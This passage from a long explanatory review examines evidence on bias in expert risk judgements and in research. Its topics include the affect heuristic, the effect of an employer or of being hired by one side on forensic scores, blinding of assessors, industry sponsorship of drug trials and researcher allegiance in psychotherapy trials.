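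In ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology, the students' average rating of whichever the text had not discussed, risk or benefit, moved in the direction the theory predicts. For example, students who read only that nuclear power was safe also raised their rating of its benefits, from 5.25 to 6.02 on a ten-point scale. But individual responses were much less consistent. Only half of the texts moved even the rating they discussed in the intended direction. Where they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time. The study also had no group that read an irrelevant text, which would have shown how much ratings change when people simply answer twice.

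Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same texts and an analysis plan they had registered in advance. They replicated the main result, with one exception.

| What the text said | Rating the text did not discuss | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
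| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |

After reading only about a technology's benefits, people rated it about six tenths of a point less risky. This is probably the best evidence that a favourable attitude by itself lowers a judgement of risk. However, the affect heuristic also predicts that people who read that a technology is of little use will think it riskier, and they didn't. Efendic and colleagues suggest that bad news about benefits may arouse too little feeling to have this effect, or that people correctly sense that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

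They also point out that neither experiment showed that feeling was the cause. Some participants may have taken "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Others may have reasoned that society would not rely so heavily on something unsafe, which is a reasonable inference for someone who knows little else about it. The participants were also lay people giving a general impression, with no test results to consult and no penalty for being wrong. An expert with evidence to consult has less need of a general impression, so the effect could be much smaller or absent.

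### Scientists and their employers

Toxicologists are experts in judging the risks of chemicals. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) put the same questions about chemicals to the public and to members of the Society of Toxicology, the American professional body. The toxicologists worried much less than the public did, but those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. The toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. Animal studies are much of their evidence, so this disagreement leaves a lot of room for judgement. A survey of the British Toxicology Society a few years later found a similar split between industry and the universities.

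Feeling seems to matter among toxicologists too. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which British toxicologists quickly rated each of 30 chemicals from bad to good. They then judged the risk of a very small exposure, less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to be concerned. Nearly everything ought to count as safe at that level, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists still tended to judge the chemicals they had rated as bad to be riskier, with a median correlation of −0.50. However, a toxicologist may have a bad feeling about benzene because it causes leukaemia, and may doubt that regulators have set the limit in the right place. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the toxicologists' feelings replaced their knowledge or summarised it.

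Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear power and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government thought the risks greater than business consultants and scientists in federal organisations or private laboratories did. The difference between state and federal scientists is interesting because the federal government was responsible for finding somewhere to bury the waste, and the states were where it might be buried. A scientist with a public salary and no shares could therefore still have an employer with a strong preference.

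These surveys show that experts' opinions of a risk vary with where they work. They don't show that the employer changed anyone's opinion, because selection or better knowledge could produce the same gap. A chemist who thinks people worry too much about pesticides is more likely to join a pesticide company, and may then see safety data that university colleagues never see. Somebody who works on food colourings may also have different substances in mind when answering a question about "chemicals" than somebody who investigates spills.

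Selection may account for part of the gap. Frances Lynn (1986) surveyed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists and found that those in industry were more likely to choose scientific assumptions that made a substance look safe. They were also more politically conservative. A job at a chemical company might change a doctor's view of carcinogens but is less likely to change the doctor's politics, so some of the difference presumably existed before they were hired. To find out how much, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they changed employers.

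The surveys also recorded opinions about risk rather than risk assessments. A toxicologist who thinks the public worries too much about chemicals may still count tumours the same way as a colleague at a university.

### Experts who believed that one side had hired them

Some American states can confine sex offenders after they have served their sentences if a court finds them likely to offend again. These cases often depend on the competing assessments of two psychologists, one for each side, who have read much the same file. The prosecution's expert usually sees more risk. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that real cases can't show whether being hired by one side changes an expert's judgement, because lawyers look for experts who will support them.

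Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by deceiving their participants. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment instruments, on condition that they came back a few weeks later to score some case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the training and 108 returned. Each then spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who described a large but fictitious legal consultation and said that he represented either the prosecution or the defence, a side the researchers had chosen at random. The experts then scored the files for about $400 a day. They all received the same files, which came from real past cases, and only four of them guessed that they were being deceived.

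Scoring the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) takes more judgement than scoring the Static-99R. The PCL-R has 20 items, each worth up to two points, and some of them call for an impression of the offender's character, such as whether he or she is glib or superficially charming. A total of 30 or more out of 40 usually counts as dangerous. The Static-99R has a maximum score of 12 and consists mostly of facts that a scorer can look up, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions.

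In *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main cases about three points higher on the PCL-R, on average, than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The gap on the Static-99R was smaller, and was statistically significant in only one of four cases. The largest difference between the two sides' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a difference of that size would mean that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scored higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two sides' scores still overlapped a great deal. In one case, they ranged from about 12 to 35 for prosecution experts and from about 17 to 34 for defence experts.

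Murrie and colleagues also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to imitate what a court would see. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher. The researchers compared this with the 2% or 3% they would expect from normal scoring error. That comparison is a bit misleading, because the expected figure assumes that experts agree as closely as they do in research settings, and these experts didn't. If three points is 0.85 standard deviations, scores on each side had a standard deviation of about 3.5. With that spread, two experts on the same side would differ by more than six points in a given direction about 11% of the time. So allegiance to a side probably raised the figure from roughly 11% to 29%.

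That is still a large effect for a 15-minute conversation, and random assignment rules out selection and superior knowledge as explanations. The effect didn't come from a few corrupt individuals. The researchers looked for traits that set the susceptible experts apart, such as experience, specialty and attitude to sex offenders, but found none. The experts didn't know who was susceptible either, and suspected groups other than their own. Those in public institutions thought private practitioners would be vulnerable, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones. Moore and colleagues' theory of moral seduction predicts this lack of awareness.

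However, the experiment changed more than the experts' attitude. The lawyer hinted that there might be more work if the consultation went well, so the experts had a possible financial interest as well as a side. He also gave them some information. As prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were a select group who were more likely than others to reoffend. As defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk. An expert interpreting an ambiguous file could reasonably give such remarks a little weight. And because no group worked for the court, it is unclear whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The result is strong evidence that taking a side changes a risk score, but weaker evidence about the effect of enthusiasm without a side or the prospect of pay.

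Murrie and colleagues argue that the pull towards the hiring side is stronger in real cases, where experts may deal with a lawyer for months and choose whom to interview. Differences in who agrees to work for each side would add to this effect. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in death-penalty cases. About 68% would work for either side and 20% for neither. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group was the most opposed to the death penalty. None would work only for the prosecution. So some of the gap between experts in real courts exists before anyone hires them, and working for a side can then widen it.

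Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge whether a child's allegation of sexual abuse was credible. The participants read that they were working for the defence, the child's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average credibility rating was about 20 for the defence's experts, 27 for those of the child's lawyer and 28 for the court's. The defence's experts gave lower ratings than those of the child's lawyer, as expected, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and the study had fewer participants than planned. The assigned side had a small but significant effect on which evidence the participants named as most important. An evaluator's attitude may therefore affect the reasons they give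 more readily than the conclusion they reach.

Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same kind of case and the same materials, but only one produced an allegiance effect. An experiment by McAuliff and Arter may help explain why the results differ. They gave experts a child's testimony that followed either mildly or strongly suggestive police questioning. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, allegiance was more likely where the evidence was not blatantly flawed. When the questioning was bad enough, experts on both sides could see it. This fits the difference between the PCL-R and the Static-99R, because an evaluator's side can change only judgements that the evidence does not settle.

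### Enthusiastic surgeons

Medical researchers met a similar problem in studies of surgery for cirrhosis of the liver. In this disease, pressure builds up in the vein that carries blood from the gut, and the patient may bleed to death. From the 1940s surgeons tried to relieve the pressure with a shunt, a connection that lets the blood bypass the liver. The operation is long and dangerous, but many surgeons were sure that it saved lives. Grace, Muench and Chalmers (1966) collected the published studies and sorted them by design and by the investigators' enthusiasm for the operation. Freedman, Pisani and Purves reprint the result for 51 studies in their textbook *Statistics*.

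| Design of the study | Marked enthusiasm | Moderate enthusiasm | No enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control group | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Control group, not randomised | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Randomised control group | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Three quarters of the investigators who had no control group were markedly enthusiastic, as were two thirds of those who chose their own controls. None of the four who assigned patients at random were markedly enthusiastic. Four is a small sample, but if study design were unrelated to enthusiasm, the chance of this happening would be about 1%.

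This table doesn't quite show that enthusiasts get better results, though people often cite it as proof. Grace and colleagues inferred enthusiasm from the investigators' reports, after the results were in. A surgeon may have been enthusiastic because the study had gone well, and the study may have gone well because its design was poor. The table doesn't record what anyone believed beforehand, though surgeons who were already convinced probably saw less need for a control group, or thought it wrong to deny patients the operation.

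The survival figures in the same textbook show how the weaker designs misled people. After three years, about 60% of the patients who had the operation were alive in both the randomised and the non-randomised studies. Among the controls, 60% were alive in the randomised studies but only 45% in the non-randomised ones. Surgeons had evidently operated on the healthier patients and compared them with sicker ones. Blinding the person who counted the survivors would not have reduced this bias, because survival is hard to misjudge and the bias came from the choice of comparison.

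### When assessors know the treatment

Blinding the assessor should help when the outcome is subjective, such as how well a patient walks or whether a wound has healed. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, a Danish researcher on trial methods, looked for trials in which one assessor knew the patients' treatment and another didn't. Such trials hold almost everything else constant, because the two assessors judge the same patients, or at least patients in the same trial.

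Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) examined 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, whose outcomes had two categories, such as improved or not improved. They compared odds ratios, which here means the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 36% lower than blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%), and so more favourable to the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2013) examined 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, whose outcomes were measured on a rating scale. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68%, though the confidence interval was wide (14% to 230%).

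The blinded and unblinded assessors usually agreed, despite the 36% difference. A few borderline cases can produce a difference that large if the unblinded assessor tends to resolve them in the treatment's favour. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and a blinded assessor records 50 failures with the treatment and 60 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. An unblinded assessor agrees about 190 of the 200 patients, but calls five of the treated failures successes and five of the untreated successes failures. The counts are then 45 failures with the treatment and 65 without it, and the odds ratio is 0.44, about a third lower.

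The much larger MetaBLIND study (Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020), on which Hróbjartsson also worked, later found no average effect of blinding assessors. The researchers compared blinded with unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which covered 1,153 trials in total. Each meta-analysis combined trials of the same treatment, so if unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, the unblinded trials should report larger ones. For outcomes that depended on an observer's judgement, the ratio between the two sets of odds ratios was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.19. The results did not clearly differ with how subjective the outcome was. Blinding patients or the people treating them had no average effect either, although those estimates were less precise.

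Chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference between these results. The earlier reviews of two-category outcomes put the ratio at 0.64, well outside MetaBLIND's range. But the reviews' interval extended to 0.96, so a small true average effect could be compatible with both.

The comparisons also differ in what they hold constant. Hróbjartsson compared assessors within a trial, while MetaBLIND compared one trial with another, and blinded trials may differ from unblinded ones in many other ways, such as their size, their funding or the severity of the patients' illness. If some of those differences make the blinded trials look more favourable, they could hide an effect of blinding. Published descriptions of blinding are also unreliable. An assessor described as blinded may have guessed the treatment from its side effects, and one described as unblinded may have followed strict rules that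 left little to decide. These errors make the two groups of trials look more alike than they are.

Hróbjartsson's trials have the opposite problem because they are unusual. Investigators rarely pay for two assessors, and probably do so mostly where they suspect that knowing which treatment a patient received will affect the assessment. His figures may be about right for those trials but much too high for medicine as a whole.

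Assessors may also lean in different directions. Blinding prevents bias only if the assessor has a preference, and that preference may not be for the new treatment. In the 21 trials with two-category outcomes, the ratio ranged from 0.02, strongly favourable to the treatment, to 14.4, strongly unfavourable, although some of that spread is due to chance in small trials. In a later review by the same group, some trials compared taking a drug by mouth with receiving it intravenously, and the unblinded assessors seemed to favour the intravenous drip, which was the established method. Opposing biases could cancel out, so an average over a thousand trials could be near zero even if many individual assessors were biased.

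Murrie and colleagues assigned each expert a side, so they knew which direction of bias to look for, but the reviews of medical trials could only assume that assessors hoped the new treatment would work. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked whether assessors who were more involved in running a trial were more biased and found no significant association. However, involvement is a crude measure of what someone hopes to find. The trials would be more informative if investigators asked each assessor beforehand which treatment they expected to do better.

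## Money and belief in drug and psychotherapy trials

Trial reports seldom record what the investigators hoped to find, but they usually name the funder and often show whether an author invented the treatment or trained the people who delivered it. Researchers have used these clues to look for bias across thousands of trials. Those who study drugs have mostly looked for sponsor bias, a tendency for results or conclusions to favor the funder. Talking therapies seldom have a manufacturer, so psychotherapy researchers have mostly looked at allegiance.

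### Who pays for the trial

The best-known summary of the research on sponsors is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers included more than 8,000 trials.

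Lundh and colleagues report their findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the proportion of one group with some feature divided by the proportion of another group with it, so 1 means no difference. The ratio for favourable efficacy results was 1.27, so if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, industry-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
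|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The figure on harms is the most relevant to a question about risk, but it is almost useless because it comes from only four papers. Lundh and colleagues grade the evidence as very low in quality. If 30 of every 100 independent studies made a product look safe, the confidence interval would be consistent with anywhere from 19 to 88 of every 100 sponsored studies doing so. The review nevertheless describes the two groups' results on harms as "similar", and Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2018) wrote "no difference" in the journal version. Both phrases could mislead, because four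 papers were too few to detect even a large difference, and the estimate is slightly higher than the one for conclusions.

The evidence on efficacy is better, though Lundh and colleagues grade it only as moderate, and they grade the evidence on conclusions as low. But Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence of bias "definitive" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

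Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and non-sponsored studies in how investigators randomised patients, hid the next assignment from the staff who enrolled them, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding. Reviewers normally judge a trial's risk of bias by checking these things, so Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsored studies have a bias that the standard checks cannot explain.

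### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

A company can design a trial to favour its product even if the investigators then randomise and blind perfectly. It can choose a weak rival as the comparison, or a strong rival at too low a dose. Too high a dose can give the rival more side effects and so make the company's own drug look safer. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, an analysis of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, considers how sponsorship may affect doses, the speed of increasing them, the rules for admitting patients, and repeated publication of the same trial.

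Companies can also choose to measure an outcome that suits them. A surrogate outcome is a measurement used in place of what patients care about, such as cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* compares trials published from 2013 to 2015. On clinical outcomes such as death or illness, the odds ratio for a favourable outcome was 1.50 in trials with for-profit funding and 1.27 in those with mixed or non-profit funding. On surrogate outcomes, it was 3.72 with for-profit funding and about 1.6 with either mixed or non-profit funding. The trials tested different treatments, so better products could explain part of the gap, but it would be odd for them to improve laboratory measurements so much more than patients' health. Trials of devices and procedures in the same survey showed no difference between funders.

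Similarly, whoever designs a safety trial has to decide which harm to look for. After the painkiller Vioxx was approved, its maker Merck ran a trial whose stated purpose was to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A trial can measure stomach problems accurately and still leave a doctor with too favourable an impression of the drug.

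Companies can also bias the evidence by choosing which trials to publish. Suppose a company runs ten trials of its drug against an equally good rival. By luck, its drug comes out ahead in five and behind in five. The company publishes all five wins and two of the losses. Doctors will read that the drug did better in five trials out of seven, and inspecting those seven trials won't reveal the bias, because each was conducted properly.

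Finally, the authors can write a conclusion more favorable than the data support. Lundh and colleagues' ratio of 0.83 for agreement between results and conclusions means that if the two matched in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. Independent researchers do this too, as Cope and Allison found with sugary drinks, but apparently less often.

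Standard checks miss most of this because they assess whether investigators ran a trial properly. Investigators can run a trial properly and still compare the treatment with a weak alternative, and a reviewer who has only the published reports cannot inspect the unpublished ones.

### Whether sponsors just test better drugs

The choice of which drugs to test could be an innocent explanation for much of the Cochrane result. A late-stage trial costs a company tens of millions of dollars, so it tests the drugs it expects to work. A university group might test an old drug that people have begun to doubt. This selection would give sponsored trials more successes, and a comparison between different drugs cannot rule it out.

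The antipsychotic trials are evidence that selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Olanzapine may really be better than risperidone, and risperidone better than quetiapine, but then quetiapine should not beat olanzapine. If the trials measured the same thing in similar patients, these three results cannot all be right.

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, found something similar for statins, which lower cholesterol. They collected 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug, and labelled one drug in each trial the test drug, choosing the newer one if both were statins. Among the 95 trials with declared industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times higher if its maker had paid for the trial, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times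 higher. Both estimates are very imprecise, with intervals of 4 to 93 and 7 to 168, but even the low ends are large.

When Bero and colleagues instead compared industry-funded trials with all the others, they found no clear difference. Presumably the effects of funding by rival drug makers roughly cancelled out. A study that sorts trials only into "industry" and "not industry" can therefore miss a strong sponsor effect.

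The economist Tamar Oostrom compared how the same drugs performed in trials with different funders. In 1993 Wyeth introduced an antidepressant, Effexor, to compete with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) repeated this comparison across 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

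For example, in placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine that had the manufacturer's involvement, 47% of patients improved on the drug and 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The drug's apparent benefit was therefore 14 points larger when the manufacturer was involved. Subtracting the placebo group's result matters because some trials enrol patients who would get better anyway.

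Across all the drugs, a drug's advantage over the alternatives in its trial looked 49% larger when its maker sponsored the trial than in the same match-up without the maker's sponsorship. Sponsored drugs were also much more likely to come first in their trials. The effect was larger when Oostrom compared industry-funded trials only with each other (83%) than when she compared them with trials that had no company involved (39%), as one would expect if a rival's money tilts a trial against the drug. The antidepressant trials produced most of the effect, and the estimate for antipsychotics alone was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

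Oostrom also found that the innocent explanation is partly true. Companies do test more effective drugs than governments and universities do, and they also choose weaker competitors. Her 49% is the effect that remains after accounting for both. It shrank only slightly when she excluded all trials from before approval. This suggests that little of the effect arises because companies test drugs early, when lucky results can win approval, while others test them later and find their true, lower efficacy.

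Oostrom then looked for the cause of the effect. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in length, dose, size and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, and adjusting for differences in these characteristics hardly changed the effect. Manipulating doses therefore probably matters less in these trials than critics of the industry suppose. Including unpublished trials reduced the effect a lot, and she attributes most of it to publication bias, meaning that trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. Some design choices can't be detected from a trial's report, so they may account for part of the rest.

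This is a problem for the theory of moral seduction. If the effect comes mainly from companies choosing which trials to publish, the psychiatrists who rated the patients may have judged them fairly, and readers would still be misled. Moore and colleagues could reply that the people who decide a disappointing trial isn't worth writing up are also sincere. But then their remedy, making evaluators independent of the client, would help only if the evaluators also controlled publication.

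### Newer and smaller estimates

Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues in Denmark have since tried to measure the effect of funding with the method that MetaBLIND used for blinding, which compares trials of the same treatment within each meta-analysis. Their 2023 paper, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight such studies, with 2,725 trials. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.05, where a figure above 1 means that the treatment looked better in commercially funded trials, but the interval included no difference.

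That average combines two groups of studies with different results. In those that only recorded who paid for the trial, the ratio was 0.94, again with no clear difference. In those that rated the risk that a commercial funder had influenced the trial, the ratio was 1.14, which was statistically significant. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, but they say it needs confirmation because there were only eight studies. If it is confirmed, commercial funding may do little harm when the funder has no control over design, analysis or reporting.

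*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides weak evidence for the same pattern. Among 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded jointly with others. However, people cite successes more than failures, so both percentages are probably far higher than for all trials. Companies may also choose to fully fund the trials they are surest about.

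A larger project of this kind has pooled data on 4,936 trials. Using about a fifth of the data, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report a preliminary ratio of 1.11 in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. The main results are expected in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*. More than a third of the trials in the database did not report their funding, which will limit what anyone can learn from them.

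In cardiovascular trials, industry involvement may have no effect on treatment estimates. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports a ratio of 1.01 for industry involvement, but industry had funded 88% of the trials, which left few trials without industry funding for comparison.

One reason these estimates are so much smaller than Oostrom's may be that most of them group all commercial funders together, including the maker of a rival drug, as Bero and colleagues did when they found no clear difference. Psychiatric drugs may also be unusual, since patients' improvement depends on an observer's rating and the true advantage over a placebo is often small, so a modest absolute exaggeration is a large percentage. The Cochrane ratio of 1.27 measures how often studies are favourable rather than how large their effects are. If many trials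 end close to the threshold for statistical significance, a slight exaggeration will push many of them over it.

The philosopher Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that researchers should drop the idea of funding bias. He says that nobody has identified a clear mechanism or shown compelling evidence of systematic error, and that critics treat industry money as a kind of original sin. He has a point about classification, because if sponsors mainly benefit from unpublished trials, the bias is publication bias, and money is the motive for it rather than a separate kind of bias. He is also right that a reader can't assume that any particular industry trial is wrong, especially if the average exaggeration is about a tenth. But Oostrom does identify a mechanism, and the bias misleads a doctor choosing between Effexor and Prozac, however it is classified.

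### What the researcher believes

Psychotherapy researchers usually measure allegiance by the reprint method. They read a published trial for signs that the authors favour one therapy, for instance that an author developed it or that the introduction argues for it. This method has the same weakness as Grace and colleagues' ratings of surgeons, because authors write the introduction after they know the results.

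Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, tried to improve on this with 29 studies that compared treatments. Besides using the reprint method, they asked each researcher to rate their own allegiance and asked colleagues who knew the researcher well to rate it too. All three measures were related to which treatment did better, and together they explained 69% of the variance in the studies' results.

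That is hard to believe as an estimate of bias, mainly because the colleagues and the researchers presumably knew how the trials had turned out. Anyone asked which therapy a colleague prefers will tend to name the one that did better in the colleague's trials, so the ratings may have partly recorded the results they were supposed to predict. Chance is a smaller problem, since three measures unrelated to the results would explain only about 11% of the variance among 29 studies.

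Later estimates are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome. Squaring that gives about 7% of the variance in outcomes, a tenth of Luborsky and colleagues' figure. The correlation was fairly stable across types of treatment, types of patient and ways of measuring allegiance.

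The blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) explains that meta-analysts who believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find evidence of it. So the people who study this bias may have it themselves. Their beliefs could affect choices such as which trials to include and how to rate a lukewarm introduction. But the evidence could also have shaped their beliefs, since a researcher who finds a strong association has good reason to start believing in it. The allegiance effect itself has the same ambiguity. Munder was not neutral either, as he had argued in two earlier papers that allegiance biases results.

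Dragioti and colleagues compared trials within meta-analyses, as the funding studies did, so their estimate is the easiest to compare with those studies. Among their 240 trials, odds ratios were on average 1.31 times as favourable to the therapy when an author had allegiance to it (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Trials with allegiance gave more favourable results in 18 of the 30 meta-analyses and less favourable results in the other 12. The 22 meta-analyses of cognitive behavioural therapy showed almost no effect of allegiance (1.07), so most of the average effect came from the eight meta-analyses of other therapies.

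The ratio was much higher, at 2.39, where an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. This fits the idea that stronger attachment produces more bias, but it is based on only six comparisons, and the interval runs from 1.15 to 4.99. Where authors had weaker ties, such as training or supervising the therapists without having developed the therapy, the ratio was 0.64. That would mean a bias against the therapy, though it may be due to chance.

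### Whether allegiance only tracks the better treatment

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because researchers may become attached to therapies they have seen work. Psychotherapy researchers call this the true-efficacy hypothesis. If it is right, allegiance results from real differences between treatments, and adjusting results for allegiance would remove real information about those differences.

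Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested whether researchers simply favour whichever treatment is better. If they do, their preferences should not predict results when the treatments are equally good. Munder and colleagues therefore looked only at different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which they took to be equally effective. They found 20 studies with 29 direct comparisons between versions, rated the researchers' allegiance from the reports, and checked whether it predicted which version reduced patients' symptoms more.

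The true-efficacy hypothesis predicted no association between allegiance and outcomes. Allegiance explained 12% of the variance in outcomes, a correlation of about 0.35, which is no lower than the average across psychotherapy research. If real differences between treatments had caused most of that average correlation, the correlation should have been much lower once those differences were removed.

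This is the most important result on belief, but it has weaknesses. The test assumes that the versions are equivalent. The comparisons differed little from one another, which supports the assumption, but 29 comparisons are too few to rule out small real differences that researchers had noticed. Another weakness is that Munder and colleagues rated allegiance from finished reports.

The bias may also be small in practice, because 12% of a small variation is very little. If the comparisons' results had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the usual scale of effect sizes, a researcher whose allegiance was one standard deviation stronger than average would get a result about 0.1 better. Researchers call 0.2 a small effect on this scale. A difference of 0.1 could change which of two similar therapies appears more effective, but it could not make a useless therapy look excellent.

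The study also does not rule out that believers deliver a therapy better. If they do, patients in their trials really would improve more, but the result would mislead a clinic with less devoted staff.

Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, compared methodologically weak and strong studies among 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The association between allegiance and outcome was stronger where the methods were poor. If allegiance reflected real differences between treatments, careful trials should have shown those differences at least as clearly as careless ones. The conceptual quality of the treatments seemed to explain part of the association, which suggests that researchers sometimes compared their preferred treatment with a poorly conceived version of the alternative.

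Psychotherapy trials can also involve a weak rival treatment, much as a drug company can choose a weak rival for its product. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* found that many trials of humanistic therapy were run by researchers who preferred another treatment, and that many of these trials did not use a bona fide version of humanistic therapy, meaning one that its own practitioners would recognise as the real thing. Like Moore and colleagues' work on auditors, the paper treats allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to trust one's own ideas, and does not claim that anyone skewed results on purpose.

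Dragioti and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. The overall quality of the trials made no clear difference to the allegiance effect. The effect was significant in trials where nobody checked that therapists delivered the treatment as intended (1.54) and absent where somebody did (0.99), but the two intervals overlap a great deal, so the difference may be chance. Their measure of overall quality mostly covered randomisation, blinding and missing data, while Munder and colleagues' measure included whether the two treatments were compared in a balanced way, which is where an enthusiast has the most room to influence the result.

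*Allegiance Association or Bias?* has the design closest to Oostrom's. It paired trials that tested the same therapies for the same disorder but were run by researchers with opposite preferences. Signs of bias appeared in five of the seven closely matched pairs and five of the twelve weakly matched ones. This somewhat supports the bias hypothesis, because a real effect should be clearest in the best-matched comparisons. But seven pairs is a very small sample, and the main outcome was the researchers' conclusions, which are easier to bias than the data.

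Berman and Reich (2010), in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, warn against treating a potential confound as a proven cause. Researchers who are devoted to a therapy may differ from others in many ways that could affect the results, such as their experience with it and the patients they see, and no one can assign researchers an allegiance at random. Munder and colleagues conclude from their 2012 study that allegiance "should be regarded as a causal factor", which goes a bit beyond what the study can prove. It rules out the most plausible rival explanation, at least for one group of therapies, but does not account for the other ways in which devoted researchers may differ.

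### Money against belief

Most of the figures for money and belief can't be compared because they use different units. The Cochrane review counts favourable studies, Oostrom measures a drug's lead over its competitors, and a correlation shows how well allegiance predicts results but not how much results change with it. The within-meta-analysis studies do share a scale.

| What set the trials apart | Ratio of odds ratios (above 1 = treatment looks better) | 95% confidence interval | Source |
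|---|---|---|---|
| An author had allegiance to the therapy | 1.31 | 1.03 to 1.66 | Dragioti and colleagues |
| Commercial funding, all eight studies | 1.05 | 0.94 to 1.18 | Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2023 |
| High risk that a commercial funder influenced the trial | 1.14 | 1.03 to 1.27 | Nejstgaard and colleagues, 2023 |
| Commercial funding, preliminary result | 1.11 | 1.04 to 1.19 | Nejstgaard and colleagues, larger project |

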